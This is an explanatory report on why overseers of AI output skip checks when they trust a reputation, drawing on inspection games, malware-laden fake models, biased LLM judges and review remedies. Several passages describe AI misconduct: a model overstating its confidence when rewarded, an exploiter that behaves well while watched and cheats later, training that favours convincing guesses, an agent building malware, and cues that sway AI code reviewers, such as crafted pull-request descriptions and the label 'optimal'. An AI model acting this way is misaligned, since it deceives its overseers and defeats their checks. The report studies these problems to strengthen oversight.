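Suppose the supplier gains *g* = 1 from each bad item that gets through and loses *k* = 4 for each one caught, and a check detects a bad item with probability *d* = 0.8. The threshold for deterring the supplier is then checking 25% of the items. If a good reputation leads the reviewer to check only 5%, she catches 4% of the bad items, and the supplier gains an average of 0.96 × 1 − 0.04 × 4 = 0.80 from each bad item. To deter the supplier at that rate of checking, the loss would have to be 24 times the gain instead of four times.

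| Case | *g* | *k* | *d* | Share the reviewer has to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting example | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 25% |
| Hurried checks find half as many faults | 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 50% |
| Supplier loses less when caught | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 62.5% |
| Supplier gains 20 times as much | 20 | 4 | 0.8 | More than 100% |

In the last case, even checking every item wouldn't be enough, because a check misses one bad item in five and the supplier has so much to gain from the ones that get through.

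*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) applies similar reasoning to ticket inspectors. Dodging the fare stops saving money on average once the chance of an inspection reaches the fare divided by the fine, so with a €3 fare and a €60 fine, inspecting 5% of passengers is enough. In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that the city's inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors in time. A supplier who knows that reviewers skip the work of well-known models can avoid checks in a similar way.

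The reviewer has an incentive problem too. In the earlier checking example, a check was worth its cost only if more than 5% of outputs were wrong. If the supplier keeps bad work below 5%, the reviewer saves money by not checking, which makes cheating profitable again. The two sides are in balance only when 5% of outputs are bad and the reviewer checks 25% of all outputs. Raising the supplier's loss from 4 to 9 halves the checking needed to 12.5%, but the share of bad work stays at 5% because it depends on the reviewer's costs.

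Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, describe the same difficulty in training one AI model to audit another. Stronger penalties for the audited model weaken the auditor's incentive to audit. Avenhaus's solution for human inspectors is to announce a rate of checking in advance and keep to it. That is hard for a busy reviewer, who must keep checking work she now has good reason to think is fine.

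### Overselling

In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company Workado of overselling a tool for detecting AI-written text, which it had advertised as 98% accurate. Independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general text, and the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. Workado settled, so no court ruled on the figures. The FTC's final order forbids the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence.

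Experiments have shown that an inflated description can raise people's ratings of a chatbot, but they have not shown how many more errors people let through as a result.

A system can also oversell its own work. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) had a language model play a game in which it earned a fee whenever a user gave it a task, whether or not it succeeded. The researchers told the model its true chance of success on each task, but it still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail.

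They then gave it real maths questions and let it estimate its own chances of being right. When they asked how sure it was, its average stated confidence was 9.6 percentage points above its accuracy. In the game, the gap doubled to 19.2 points. Answers with a stated confidence of at least 90% were right 86.8% of the time outside the game and 74.0% of the time in it. The user in the game was a mathematical rule, so the experiment shows that a model can exaggerate when exaggeration is rewarded, but not whether people would believe the model.

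### Borrowed names

Security researchers have documented several cases of attackers using trusted names on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. The attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to the real documentation, but their version stole passwords and other data from Windows computers.

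The fake reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated these numbers, because 657 of the accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two patterns. A hurried developer would have seen two false cues, a famous maker and a popular download. HiddenLayer also found a possible link to attackers who had imitated a software package on npm, a site where programmers share code.

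Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that one of the most popular fake versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 contained no model, so its popularity can't have reflected the quality of its answers.

Such fakes seem to be rare. Düzgün scanned about 3.27 million public repositories and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in all (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). The scan couldn't count fakes that Hugging Face had already removed, and not every download leads to an infected computer.

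These attacks harm the person who installs the fake. Overseers who judge output have a more direct problem if a service sells one model under another's name. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial resellers of well-known models and traced their use to 187 research papers. They tested 24 offerings from three of the resellers with a program that identifies a model from its answers to carefully chosen questions, and 11 failed.

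Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers. Someone reviewing a paper that relied on such a reseller would see only the model's famous name. Zhang and colleagues don't conclude that the resellers meant to deceive anyone. A technical fault could also lower the scores, and the identification program can make mistakes.

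### False authorship

Contributors can present AI work as human, which could help them because people have been more lenient with bad arguments under a human name. They can also present human work as AI, which could help because students gave more weight to scores that they thought came from an "advanced" AI. In both cases the researchers supplied the false label, so the experiments show that a false label can work but don't measure how often contributors use one to get a lighter review. Other experiments, on code, found no effect of the label, so the advantage may often be small.

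An overseer who suspects a false label could try detection software, but the Workado case shows that she would first have to check the detector. Better detectors may exist, but advertised accuracy doesn't guarantee that a detector is better.

False claims of authorship can also distort the evidence that people later use to judge an AI system. If a junior lawyer hands in an AI-written summary as his own and it contains an invented citation, his supervisor will blame him and won't count the error against the AI tool.

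### Spending a good reputation

A supplier could do good work on routine tasks until the reviewer relaxes, then pass off bad work when a lot is at stake. *Inference of Human's Observation Strategy for Monitoring Robot's Behavior* (2019) raises, as a topic for future work, the possibility that a robot could behave safely until its supervisor stopped watching, then break her trust when it mattered most.

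Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) have since modelled a simpler version in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*. Two players meet repeatedly, and each can cooperate or cheat. A player who checks what the other did gives up some of their payoff. A trusting player checks every round until the other has cooperated three times, then checks a quarter of the time. An exploiter cooperates during those first rounds and cheats in every round after that.

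In a game of 50 rounds, the model's formula implies that the exploiter cheats about four times before the trusting player notices. If she checked only 4% of the later rounds, the exploiter would cheat about 21 times. But even with exploiters present, the trusting strategy was the most common in the model when checking reduced a player's payoff moderately and the temptation to cheat was high.

That result is less reassuring for someone supervising an agent. Every round of the model has the same stakes, so the trusting player can withstand being cheated a few times before she notices, but an agent may do serious damage with a single irreversible action.

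Perret and colleagues compare the exploiter to an AI system that behaves well while its developers watch it closely and pursues other goals once they stop. The evidence here for AI systems doing this on purpose consists of arguments and models, but people have been observed doing it. In the main campaign that Düzgün found, the attacker released model files with hidden malware and added the trigger later, so someone who tried the model soon after its release could have seen nothing wrong.

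A system can also fail an important case without any plan to do so, simply because it earned its good record on easier tasks.

### When reputation keeps suppliers honest

A good reputation also gives a supplier something to lose. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) found that when eBay sellers first received negative feedback, their weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%.

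Lost business can deter a supplier even if the reviewer rarely checks, as long as errors come to light later. Suppose she checks 5% of the work, as before, but the supplier also loses 4 whenever someone later discovers a bad item and traces it to the supplier. Each bad item that gets through still earns the supplier 1. If *v* is the share of those items that people later discover and trace, the average gain is

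*0.80 − 0.96 × 4 × v*

Passing off bad work then stops being worthwhile once *v* reaches about 21%. Code that crashes could easily reach that level, but invented citations probably don't.

People also have to blame the right supplier. Someone who gets poor medical answers from a reseller may blame Google, and Zhang and colleagues list damage to the official makers' reputations among the harms of this trade. Fifteen of the 17 resellers were run by individuals who didn't clearly disclose who they were, and four services have since closed, so a customer who discovers the substitution may have nobody to hold responsible.

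A bad reputation also does little to deter someone who can start again under a new name. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an AI agent that published a fake Llama model designed to steal login details. Five hours later, the same account published another fake under a new name. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and the security firm JFrog, which discovered them, found no real victims. An earlier version of Cabral and Hortacsu's study suggested that eBay sellers with poor records might leave and return under new identities. Others could build good feedback by buying before they started to sell.

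Reputation may also restrain behavior less after the first failure. On eBay, sellers' later negative feedback arrived 25% faster than their first and had much less effect on sales. Sellers also received more negative feedback than usual just before they left the site. Some may have been exploiting what remained of their reputation, but the bad feedback may have driven others out.

A very good reputation can also weaken a system's incentive to be honest. In Arghal and colleagues' game, a user who thinks the system is honest tends to put a failure down to bad luck. If the system's reputation is strong enough to survive one failure, it benefits from overstating its confidence, however much future business is worth to it. The user also doesn't learn how the system would have done on tasks she keeps for herself, so it can avoid a visible failure by persuading her to keep a hard task.

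### Deception and training

Bad work can also become more common without anyone deciding to deceive. Suppose a developer trains a model with a reward of 1 for an answer that graders accept, a penalty of 4 for one they reject, and 0 for "I don't know". Graders check 5% of the answers and find 80% of the faults in those. When the model can't answer a question, a convincing guess gets an average reward of 0.80, compared with 0 for "I don't know". Training will therefore tend to make guessing more common, even if the developer wanted accurate answers.

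Agarwal and colleagues use "incentivized" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, not that the model consciously reasons about rewards. This is enough to explain why training for human approval made wrong answers more convincing in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Arghal and colleagues' model is a less clear case. Its output contradicted information it had that it would probably fail, though the researchers had set up the game to reward such claims.

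The difference affects what an overseer or regulator can do. A fine or the loss of customers can deter a company that knowingly exaggerates, but it can change a trained model only if it persuades the developer to retrain it. The developer also has to check the answers that training rewards, because later checks don't change the model unless someone feeds the results back into training.

Reviewers usually can't tell from a wrong answer whether anyone intended it. They may miss it either way, because a deceiver has reason to put bad work where people rarely check, and training can leave errors uncorrected in the same places.

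## Handing the check to another AI model

An overseer who has no time to check a model's output can give it to an *LLM judge*, another language model that grades or reviews it. A judge can read a thousand answers overnight. But it was trained on text that includes people's opinions about AI models, so it may have picked up the same reputations that influence the overseer. It may also approve work without testing it.

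### Model names on blog posts

For *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a short blog post for each of the same ten titles. All three models then picked the best post for each title and scored every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. The models judged the posts with no author names, with the true names and with two sets of false names.

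Models chose posts more often when they were labeled with Claude's name and less often when they were labeled with Gemini's. Gemini chose its own posts 45.3% of the time when no names were shown, 11.3% when they were labeled as its own and 51.4% when they were labeled as Claude's. Claude chose its own posts 60% of the time under its own name and 18.5% under Gemini's. False names changed votes by up to 50 percentage points, but scores by no more than 12.

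Votes probably shifted more than scores because each vote has only one winner. If a judge scores two posts at 8.1 and 8.0, a change of 0.2 is enough to reverse its choice. The researchers also changed all three names at once, so a post could lose votes because a rival had gained a better name. They planted no errors in the posts, so the experiment can't show whether a good name makes a judge more likely to miss mistakes.

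A judge that prefers posts with its own name may also be favouring itself, whatever the name's reputation. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this without naming any model. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story ingredients, such as events and characters, from a list of 200, so there was no writing style to recognise. The same models then scored these sets out of 7. The instructions described each set as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", and half of these descriptions were false.

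The "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, regardless of which model had made the selection, and all ten judges gave higher scores with it. Without labels, the researchers found no sign that judges preferred their own selections, after adjusting for quality and strictness and excluding two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. A judge can therefore favour work just because the surrounding software labels it as the judge's own. This may explain some of the shifts in Saraf and colleagues' experiment, but not why Gemini marked itself down.

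Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, found smaller average effects in newer models. He asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in four of his own documents, changing only the filename, for example to "Document_from_Claude". Over 10,944 ratings, the average effects were mostly no more than 0.3 points out of 10, and the models didn't consistently favour their own makers.

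These averages combine larger shifts in opposite directions. Compared with rival models' names, Claude's name lowered the score Sonnet gave a book extract by 0.56 points and raised the score it gave an exam answer by 0.75. An overseer therefore can't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount.

### The word "optimal"

A label that praises the work can do more damage than a model's name. In *Structured but Fragile* (Malacaria and Zhang, 2026), four models scored plans for defending computer networks on a limited budget. The researchers could calculate which plan gave an attacker the smallest chance of success, so there was a right answer, at least under their assumptions.

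When the plans were anonymous, the best one scored an average of 4.82 out of 6 and a deliberately poor one scored 1.76. Labelling the poor plan "optimal defender" raised its score to 3.44, and in 26% of cases it scored higher than the anonymous best plan. In another version, where the instructions didn't mention reducing risk and called for numbers instead of grades such as "good" or "bad", the mislabelled plan scored higher in 71% of cases.

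Malacaria and Zhang also swapped the names of the AI models that had written some of the plans. On average, judges scored a plan no higher under their own name than when it was anonymous. The word "optimal" is closer to a confidence cue than a reputation cue, and a system can easily add it to its own work. An agent that calls its change "the optimal fix" might get a more lenient review from an LLM judge.

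### Human, AI and Chinese authors

Authorship labels also affect LLM judges. Sun and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the health questions and answers from their work on human readers. Like people, all eight gave the same answers higher trust scores when the label said a human had written them. When a meaningless tag replaced the label, scores were closer to those for the human label, which suggests that the AI label lowered scores more than the human label raised them. In the fallacy experiment with people, by contrast, the human label made the difference.

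The researchers also examined attention weights in six open models. These numbers show how much a model draws on each word. The weights per word were higher for the label than for the answer, and higher for the human label than for the AI label. But the meaningless tag often drew the most attention, so high attention to a label doesn't show that a judge relied on the label instead of the answer.

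*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on subjects such as vaccination and Taiwan. Each model rated every statement under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings. Average agreement was above 90% when the models saw no source. Telling them that an AI had written a statement changed this by less than one percentage point.

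Nationality mattered much more. Attributing statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The drop was largest in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, at about 6 points overall and 24 points on international relations. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its written reasoning was that a Chinese person would be expected to hold the opposite view, so it was judging whether the argument suited its author instead of assessing the argument itself. The statements were opinions, so the ratings don't measure how well the models detect errors.

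### Merge or test

One researcher showed three open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, short pieces of Python code, each with a line naming the AI that had supposedly submitted it. Only this name changed between conditions. For each piece, the model could either merge the code or test it first. According to the instructions, testing took three minutes and merging a bug meant losing two hours. There were 63 pieces of code, each in a clean version and a version with one planted bug.

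If a test always finds the bug, testing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a bug is above 2.5% (3 minutes divided by 120). Half the code had a bug, so a reviewer that couldn't tell good code from bad should always have tested.

The researcher measured the probability that each model assigned to merging. The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over clean and buggy code. Qwen's results depended on the language of the instructions.

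| Qwen's probability of merging | English | Polish | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No name, clean code | 16% | 34% | 51% |
| No name, buggy code | 9% | 22% | 34% |
| Change with a meaningless name | +7.7 | −2.1 | −3.1 |
| Change with AI models it recognised | +10.0 | −1.0 | +1.5 |
| Change with "Claude Opus 4.6" | +18.9 | +3.1 | +8.0 |

In English, the name Claude Opus 4.6 raised Qwen's average probability of merging from about 12.5% to 31%. Qwen's training data ended before that model came out, so Qwen was presumably responding to the name Claude. A maker's reputation can evidently help a product the reviewer knows nothing about. But a meaningless name also had a large effect, which means much of an ordinary name's effect came from having any name at all.

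The names affected the other reviewers differently. Gpt-oss was more likely to test when it saw any name, and most likely when it saw "an external assistant", which has no reputation. It was most lenient with models from OpenAI, its own maker, while Qwen ranked its own family last in English. No reviewer consistently favoured models from its own country. Each reviewer ranked the names fairly consistently, but the rankings differed between reviewers, so they can't all have reflected the models' real quality.

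This experiment directly tests whether reputation replaces checking, and the name clearly affected the choice to check. The reported effects combine clean and buggy code, so they don't show how many more bugs would get through. If Claude's name had the same effect on both kinds of code, it raised Qwen's probability of merging a bug from 9% to about 28%. The researcher had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and no reviewer ran a test. Stronger models that reason first may be less influenced by names.

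Other work suggests that such cues do affect how models judge good and bad code alike. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes a study in which Shahriar and colleagues added cues to code, such as an author's name or a note that an automated analysis had marked it safe. The cues influenced all eight models, mainly by changing how readily they reported a security flaw and less by changing how well they told flawed code from safe code.

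Attackers could use this. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that carefully refined pull request descriptions got 32 of 33 real security flaws past AI reviewers, although cruder attempts could backfire by raising suspicion. But Thornton found that misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models in a test with 100 samples.

### Wrong patches with the names hidden

Hiding names removes the effect of the label, but the judge still has to find the error. Malacaria and Zhang's judges were worse at this on harder problems, even when the plans were anonymous. The correlation between the judges' scores and the calculated risk was −0.87 for the simplest network and −0.27 for the most complex, where −1 would be perfect agreement.

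Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested AI reviewers on 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and the researchers' own corrections. Three Claude models reviewed every patch at three effort settings. The models could read the whole program and run their own tests, but did not see who had written each patch.

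| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 6% | 4 to 12 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 6% to 9% | 2 to 5 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 6% to 20% | 0.2 to 0.8 cents |

Even the best setting let through 45% of the wrong patches. The faulty refund function is the same kind of problem, since it passes its tests but fails in a case no test covers. At low effort, Opus skipped its reasoning on 18 patches and accepted all of them, including six wrong ones, much as a hurried person approves a change on sight.

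In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect but passed the patch anyway.

Some of those decisions may have been reasonable. An AI model assessed the wrong patches and found that, for 32 of the 55, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. It found only six that clearly failed to do what the request required. At high effort, Opus and Sonnet each accepted one of those six, and Haiku accepted two. The reviewers may therefore be much better at catching clear faults than the table suggests, but six patches are too few to tell.

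Opus had apparently learned many of the official fixes during training, which may also have led it to accept wrong patches. It accepted 71% of the wrong patches when its review drew on memory of the official fix, compared with 46% in other reviews. It may have accepted them because they resembled the fix it had learned, although they may also have been harder to judge.

### Which judge to trust

An overseer who hands the checking to another model still has to choose that model and decide when to believe it. If she picks the most famous one, she is relying on reputation again. In Shen and colleagues' study, a model's name alone was a poor guide to how well it judged. Opus, the most capable of the three models, rejected 18 of the 55 wrong patches at low effort and 29 at medium. Haiku, the cheapest, rejected 27 at high effort and cost less than a fifth as much as Opus at low effort.

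A judge's error rates on similar work would be more useful to her. Suppose she has 1,000 patches and one in six is wrong, roughly the share among agents' Django patches that passed the ordinary tests. Given its error rates at medium effort, Opus would reject about 136 of them. If she examined only those, she would see 88 of the 167 wrong patches, compared with about 23 if she picked 136 at random.

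The judge is therefore useful for deciding what to check first. But about 79 of the 864 patches it accepted, or 9%, would be wrong. That is above the 5% break-even rate in the earlier checking example, so by that standard the accepted patches would still need checking.

Adding a second judge helps less than it would if the two judges' misses were unrelated. Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort accepted 21 of the same wrong patches, when unrelated misses would have produced an overlap of only about 13. Asking the same judge again may help even less, since Opus gave the same verdict every time when the researchers repeated 20 of its high-effort reviews.

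AI judges can share a bias as well as a blind spot. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's summary of Germani and Spitale's study, recommends running an evaluation with and without the source, or checking the result with a second model. Comparing the two runs can directly reveal the effect of a label. Using a second model is less reliable, because all four models in that study marked down Chinese authors and all eight of Sun and colleagues' judges trusted answers less when they were labeled as coming from AI.

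To measure a judge's error rates, the overseer can plant known faults in past work and count how many the judge finds. She needs to plant many, because a short run of successes proves as little about a judge as thirty clean summaries did about the lawyer's tool. She should repeat the test when the model or its effort setting changes.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a fault. Shen and colleagues changed 11 of their 90 labels after the reviews because some tests required details nobody had asked for and others had missed real defects. Formal proof checkers avoid much of this problem by applying fixed rules, but few requests for code or legal summaries are precise enough to check that way. When a defect is borderline, the overseer may learn more from the judge's list of concerns than from its verdict, because she can ask the customer which concerns matter.

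## Changes to the review process that bring checking back

An overseer can change how she reviews, with or without help from another model. She or her employer can hide the cues she might rely on, arrange training for her, improve how they choose which outputs she checks, or reduce the effort each check takes.

A good remedy makes a reviewer accept fewer wrong outputs without rejecting many more correct ones. Suppose 90 of 100 outputs are correct, and a warning lowers her acceptance rate by ten percentage points for correct and wrong outputs alike. She then accepts one fewer wrong output and rejects nine more correct ones. If an error costs $500 and a needless rejection costs $20, the warning saves $320, but she is no better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones.

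### Hiding the source

Blinding hides the reputation cue by using software to remove the model's name, its maker and any authorship label before the reviewer sees the work. In the fallacy experiment, people who saw no label were harder on flawed comments than people who saw a human label, and no harder on sound ones. Hiding the AI label would have helped little in the code-review experiments where it made no difference. No published experiment seems to have hidden a real model's name from half of a group of reviewers and counted the planted errors that each half caught.

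Blinding adds almost no time to a review, but it prevents reviewers from using the source to decide what to check. In the example with forty outputs, a reviewer who used the source to choose her ten checks found two and a half times as many errors as one who chose at random. A firm can keep that benefit by splitting the job between two people. A coordinator who knows the source decides which outputs get a full check, and the person who checks them doesn't see the source.

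*A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) recommends a similar practice from forensic science, Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded, for experts who assess people's mental health for the courts. In outline, an examiner studies the basic evidence and records a judgement before she sees information that could sway her. A reviewer of AI output could likewise record her verdict before learning which model wrote the text, so that the record would show whether she then changed her mind. The method's benefit for AI review is unknown.

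### Holding back the advice

Another approach delays the AI's answer so that people think first. Researchers call such designs *cognitive forcing*. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a hasty judgement.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at photos of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, but for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to remove. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first.

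| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picked the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but it recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. People without AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the meals where the AI was wrong. Forcing also didn't raise overall accuracy. Judging from the figures, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the meals where the AI was right, which cancelled the gain. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the forcing group would have finished two or three percentage points behind.

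The results for the three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, but the designs take different amounts of time. A click takes a second, while a 30-second wait adds 20 minutes to a queue of forty outputs.

Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on their judgments, and did especially little for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

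Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photos showed the same man. Their AI was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, people saw the AI's answer only if they asked for it, which they did for 27% of the pairs. People who hadn't asked did better than people who had seen the answer when the AI was wrong, but worse when it was right. Overall accuracy was about the same as when everyone saw the answer from the start.

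Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce overreliance, but that people then ignore more correct advice. Their last experiment only partly fits that conclusion. In it, 86 people judged each pair first, saw the AI's verdict only if it disagreed with theirs, and could then change their answer. The table shows each kind of mistake as a share of all decisions.

| | Verdict shown at once | Verdict shown only on disagreement |
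| --- | --- | --- |
| Person wrong, AI right | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Person followed a wrong verdict | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Person made the AI's mistake without seeing its verdict | – | 1.92% |
| All mistakes | 7.70% | 6.83% |

People who saw the AI's verdict after answering rejected 84% of the wrong verdicts they saw. They also rejected 41% of the correct ones, but this figure exaggerates their underreliance, because they saw a correct verdict only when they had already got the pair wrong, and these were the hardest cases for them. Across all pairs where the AI was right, they made fewer mistakes than people who saw its verdict at once.

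The third row shows the design's weakness. In about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, the person had already made the same mistake, so no verdict appeared and nothing prompted a second look. Counting those cases, people shared the AI's errors more often than when they saw its verdict at once. The difference in total mistakes could be due to chance. An employer who uses this design should therefore also have a second reviewer check some of the cases where the person and the AI agree.

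Answering first is harder for an overseer when the output is a long text. The lawyer would have to read the case and write her own summary, which would take longer than checking the AI's. She could do part of this instead, for example by noting, before she opens the summary, which earlier decisions she expects to see in it. A code reviewer could choose three refunds to try before he reads the change. These lighter versions are untested.

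People also need enough time to benefit from answering first. Zhi and colleagues report that in the water contamination experiment, people who had 30 minutes and got the chatbot late wrote less one-sided essays than people who never had it, and found about as many arguments. When people had only 10 minutes, the chatbot came too late to help.

People may also refuse the extra effort. In BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), 3,793 adults made everyday choices, such as which route to take to an airport. One group had no chatbot, and another had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering each question. The requirement raised the median time from 6 minutes to almost 10 and lowered the share of people who finished from 94% to 70%. Employees can't drop out of their jobs as easily, but they can type anything to meet such a requirement.

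The required conversation reduced people's errors on several questions where the chatbot's advice was sound. On a question about magazine subscriptions, where the advice was muddled, the conversation made people more susceptible to a pricing trick. These comparisons are less reliable because some people dropped out, but they suggest that making people engage with an AI helps only as far as the AI is right, whereas an overseer needs to engage with the evidence.

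### Colouring the doubtful phrases

A display can also show a reviewer where to look. Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, showed 208 IBM employees an AI's answer beside a source text and asked them to rate six ways of marking how well each part of the answer matched the source. The employees' favourite was the one that coloured every phrase on a scale from red (false) to green (true).

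That design raised average trust in the AI from 2.63 to 3.31 out of 7 in the first experiment and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second. People thought it made the answer slightly easier to check, although in the second experiment the difference could be due to chance. Putting a number on every word made checking seem harder.

Do and colleagues asked people to rate the display but didn't count how many errors they found with and without the colours. People came to trust the answer more although it hadn't changed, and in the first experiment about half of it was wrong. This can be read charitably, because people who had first thought the answer accurate lowered their trust once they saw the red phrases, while people who had already noticed errors raised theirs. But the colours were reliable only because the researchers knew where the errors were. A real scoring program would colour some false phrases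 green. If it missed a fifth of the errors and a hurried reader checked only the red phrases, she could catch at most 80% of them, and she would feel safe about the rest.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 crowdworkers answer reasoning questions from a law school entrance exam and estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group's display highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A second group saw a reminder to verify the advice, and a third saw the reasoning without the final answer.

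According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which reviews the experiment, all three changes reduced overreliance in at least some cases but generally didn't improve people's ability to choose between good and bad advice. In some groups, people became more confident after choosing badly. On the law questions, participants were right 36.0% of the time alone and 46.1% with advice, and none of the three changes made a significant difference. If participants had used the advice only when it was right and their own answer otherwise, they would have scored 62.1%.

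Some displays look successful because they make people accept more of the AI's advice, good or bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI was right 75% of the time. Adding explanations and a breakdown of its advice by type of input raised the share of cases in which people rightly followed or overrode it from 61.8% to 66.9%. The share rose because people overrode the AI less often, not because they got better at spotting bad advice. They would have scored 75% by accepting all of its advice.

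### Training the reviewer

Training is meant to make readers more careful without changing the output they read. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians recruited in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual resources.

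Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into three of the six. Physicians who saw no inserted errors scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases without the errors and 76.1% with them.

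These averages understate the harm on the faulty cases, because half of the second group's cases had no inserted error. If both groups did equally well on the cases without errors, physicians in the second group got the first-choice diagnosis right in about 62% of the faulty ones. So they often overcame the bad advice or never saw it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

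The trial shows that a 20-hour course doesn't fully protect physicians from wrong AI advice. It can't show whether the course helped, or whether it made physicians reject more correct advice, because everyone had taken it. Both groups had the same time limit of 12.5 minutes per patient, which was not especially tight.

Other studies of training had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that lessons about AI improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task. It also cites a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short course didn't reduce reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limits before using a chatbot to work on a diagnosis. They still couldn't reliably tell when it was helping and when it was misleading them.

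The results of Skitka's flight tasks may explain some of this. Teaching students about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. A trained reader can be more sceptical of the claims in a summary and still not know what it left out.

### Audits, planted errors and stakes

Employers can also change which outputs are checked. In a random audit, someone with enough time fully verifies a sample of the outputs that reviewers have approved. Because the sample is chosen at random, a good reputation can't exempt a model from checking.

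Audits measure how much approved work is faulty, but they need large samples. Suppose an auditor examines 200 approved summaries and finds six faulty ones. The best estimate of the fault rate is 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 6%. That is too wide to tell whether the rate is below the 5% at which checking stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example. At 20 minutes per summary, the audit would take about 67 hours. A firm can spread that over a year, provided the model doesn't change in the meantime.

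An audit reveals little about why errors got through. To find out, the firm can plant errors and count how many a reviewer catches. Airport security software does something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

Suppose a firm plants 20 faults in a reviewer's queue and she finds 12. Her detection rate is about 60%, though with so few faults it could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If she also finds nine real faults in the same queue, there were probably about 15, and she missed about six. This estimate works only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. A reviewer who catches 20 misspelled names may still miss a refund function that fails for orders with several items.

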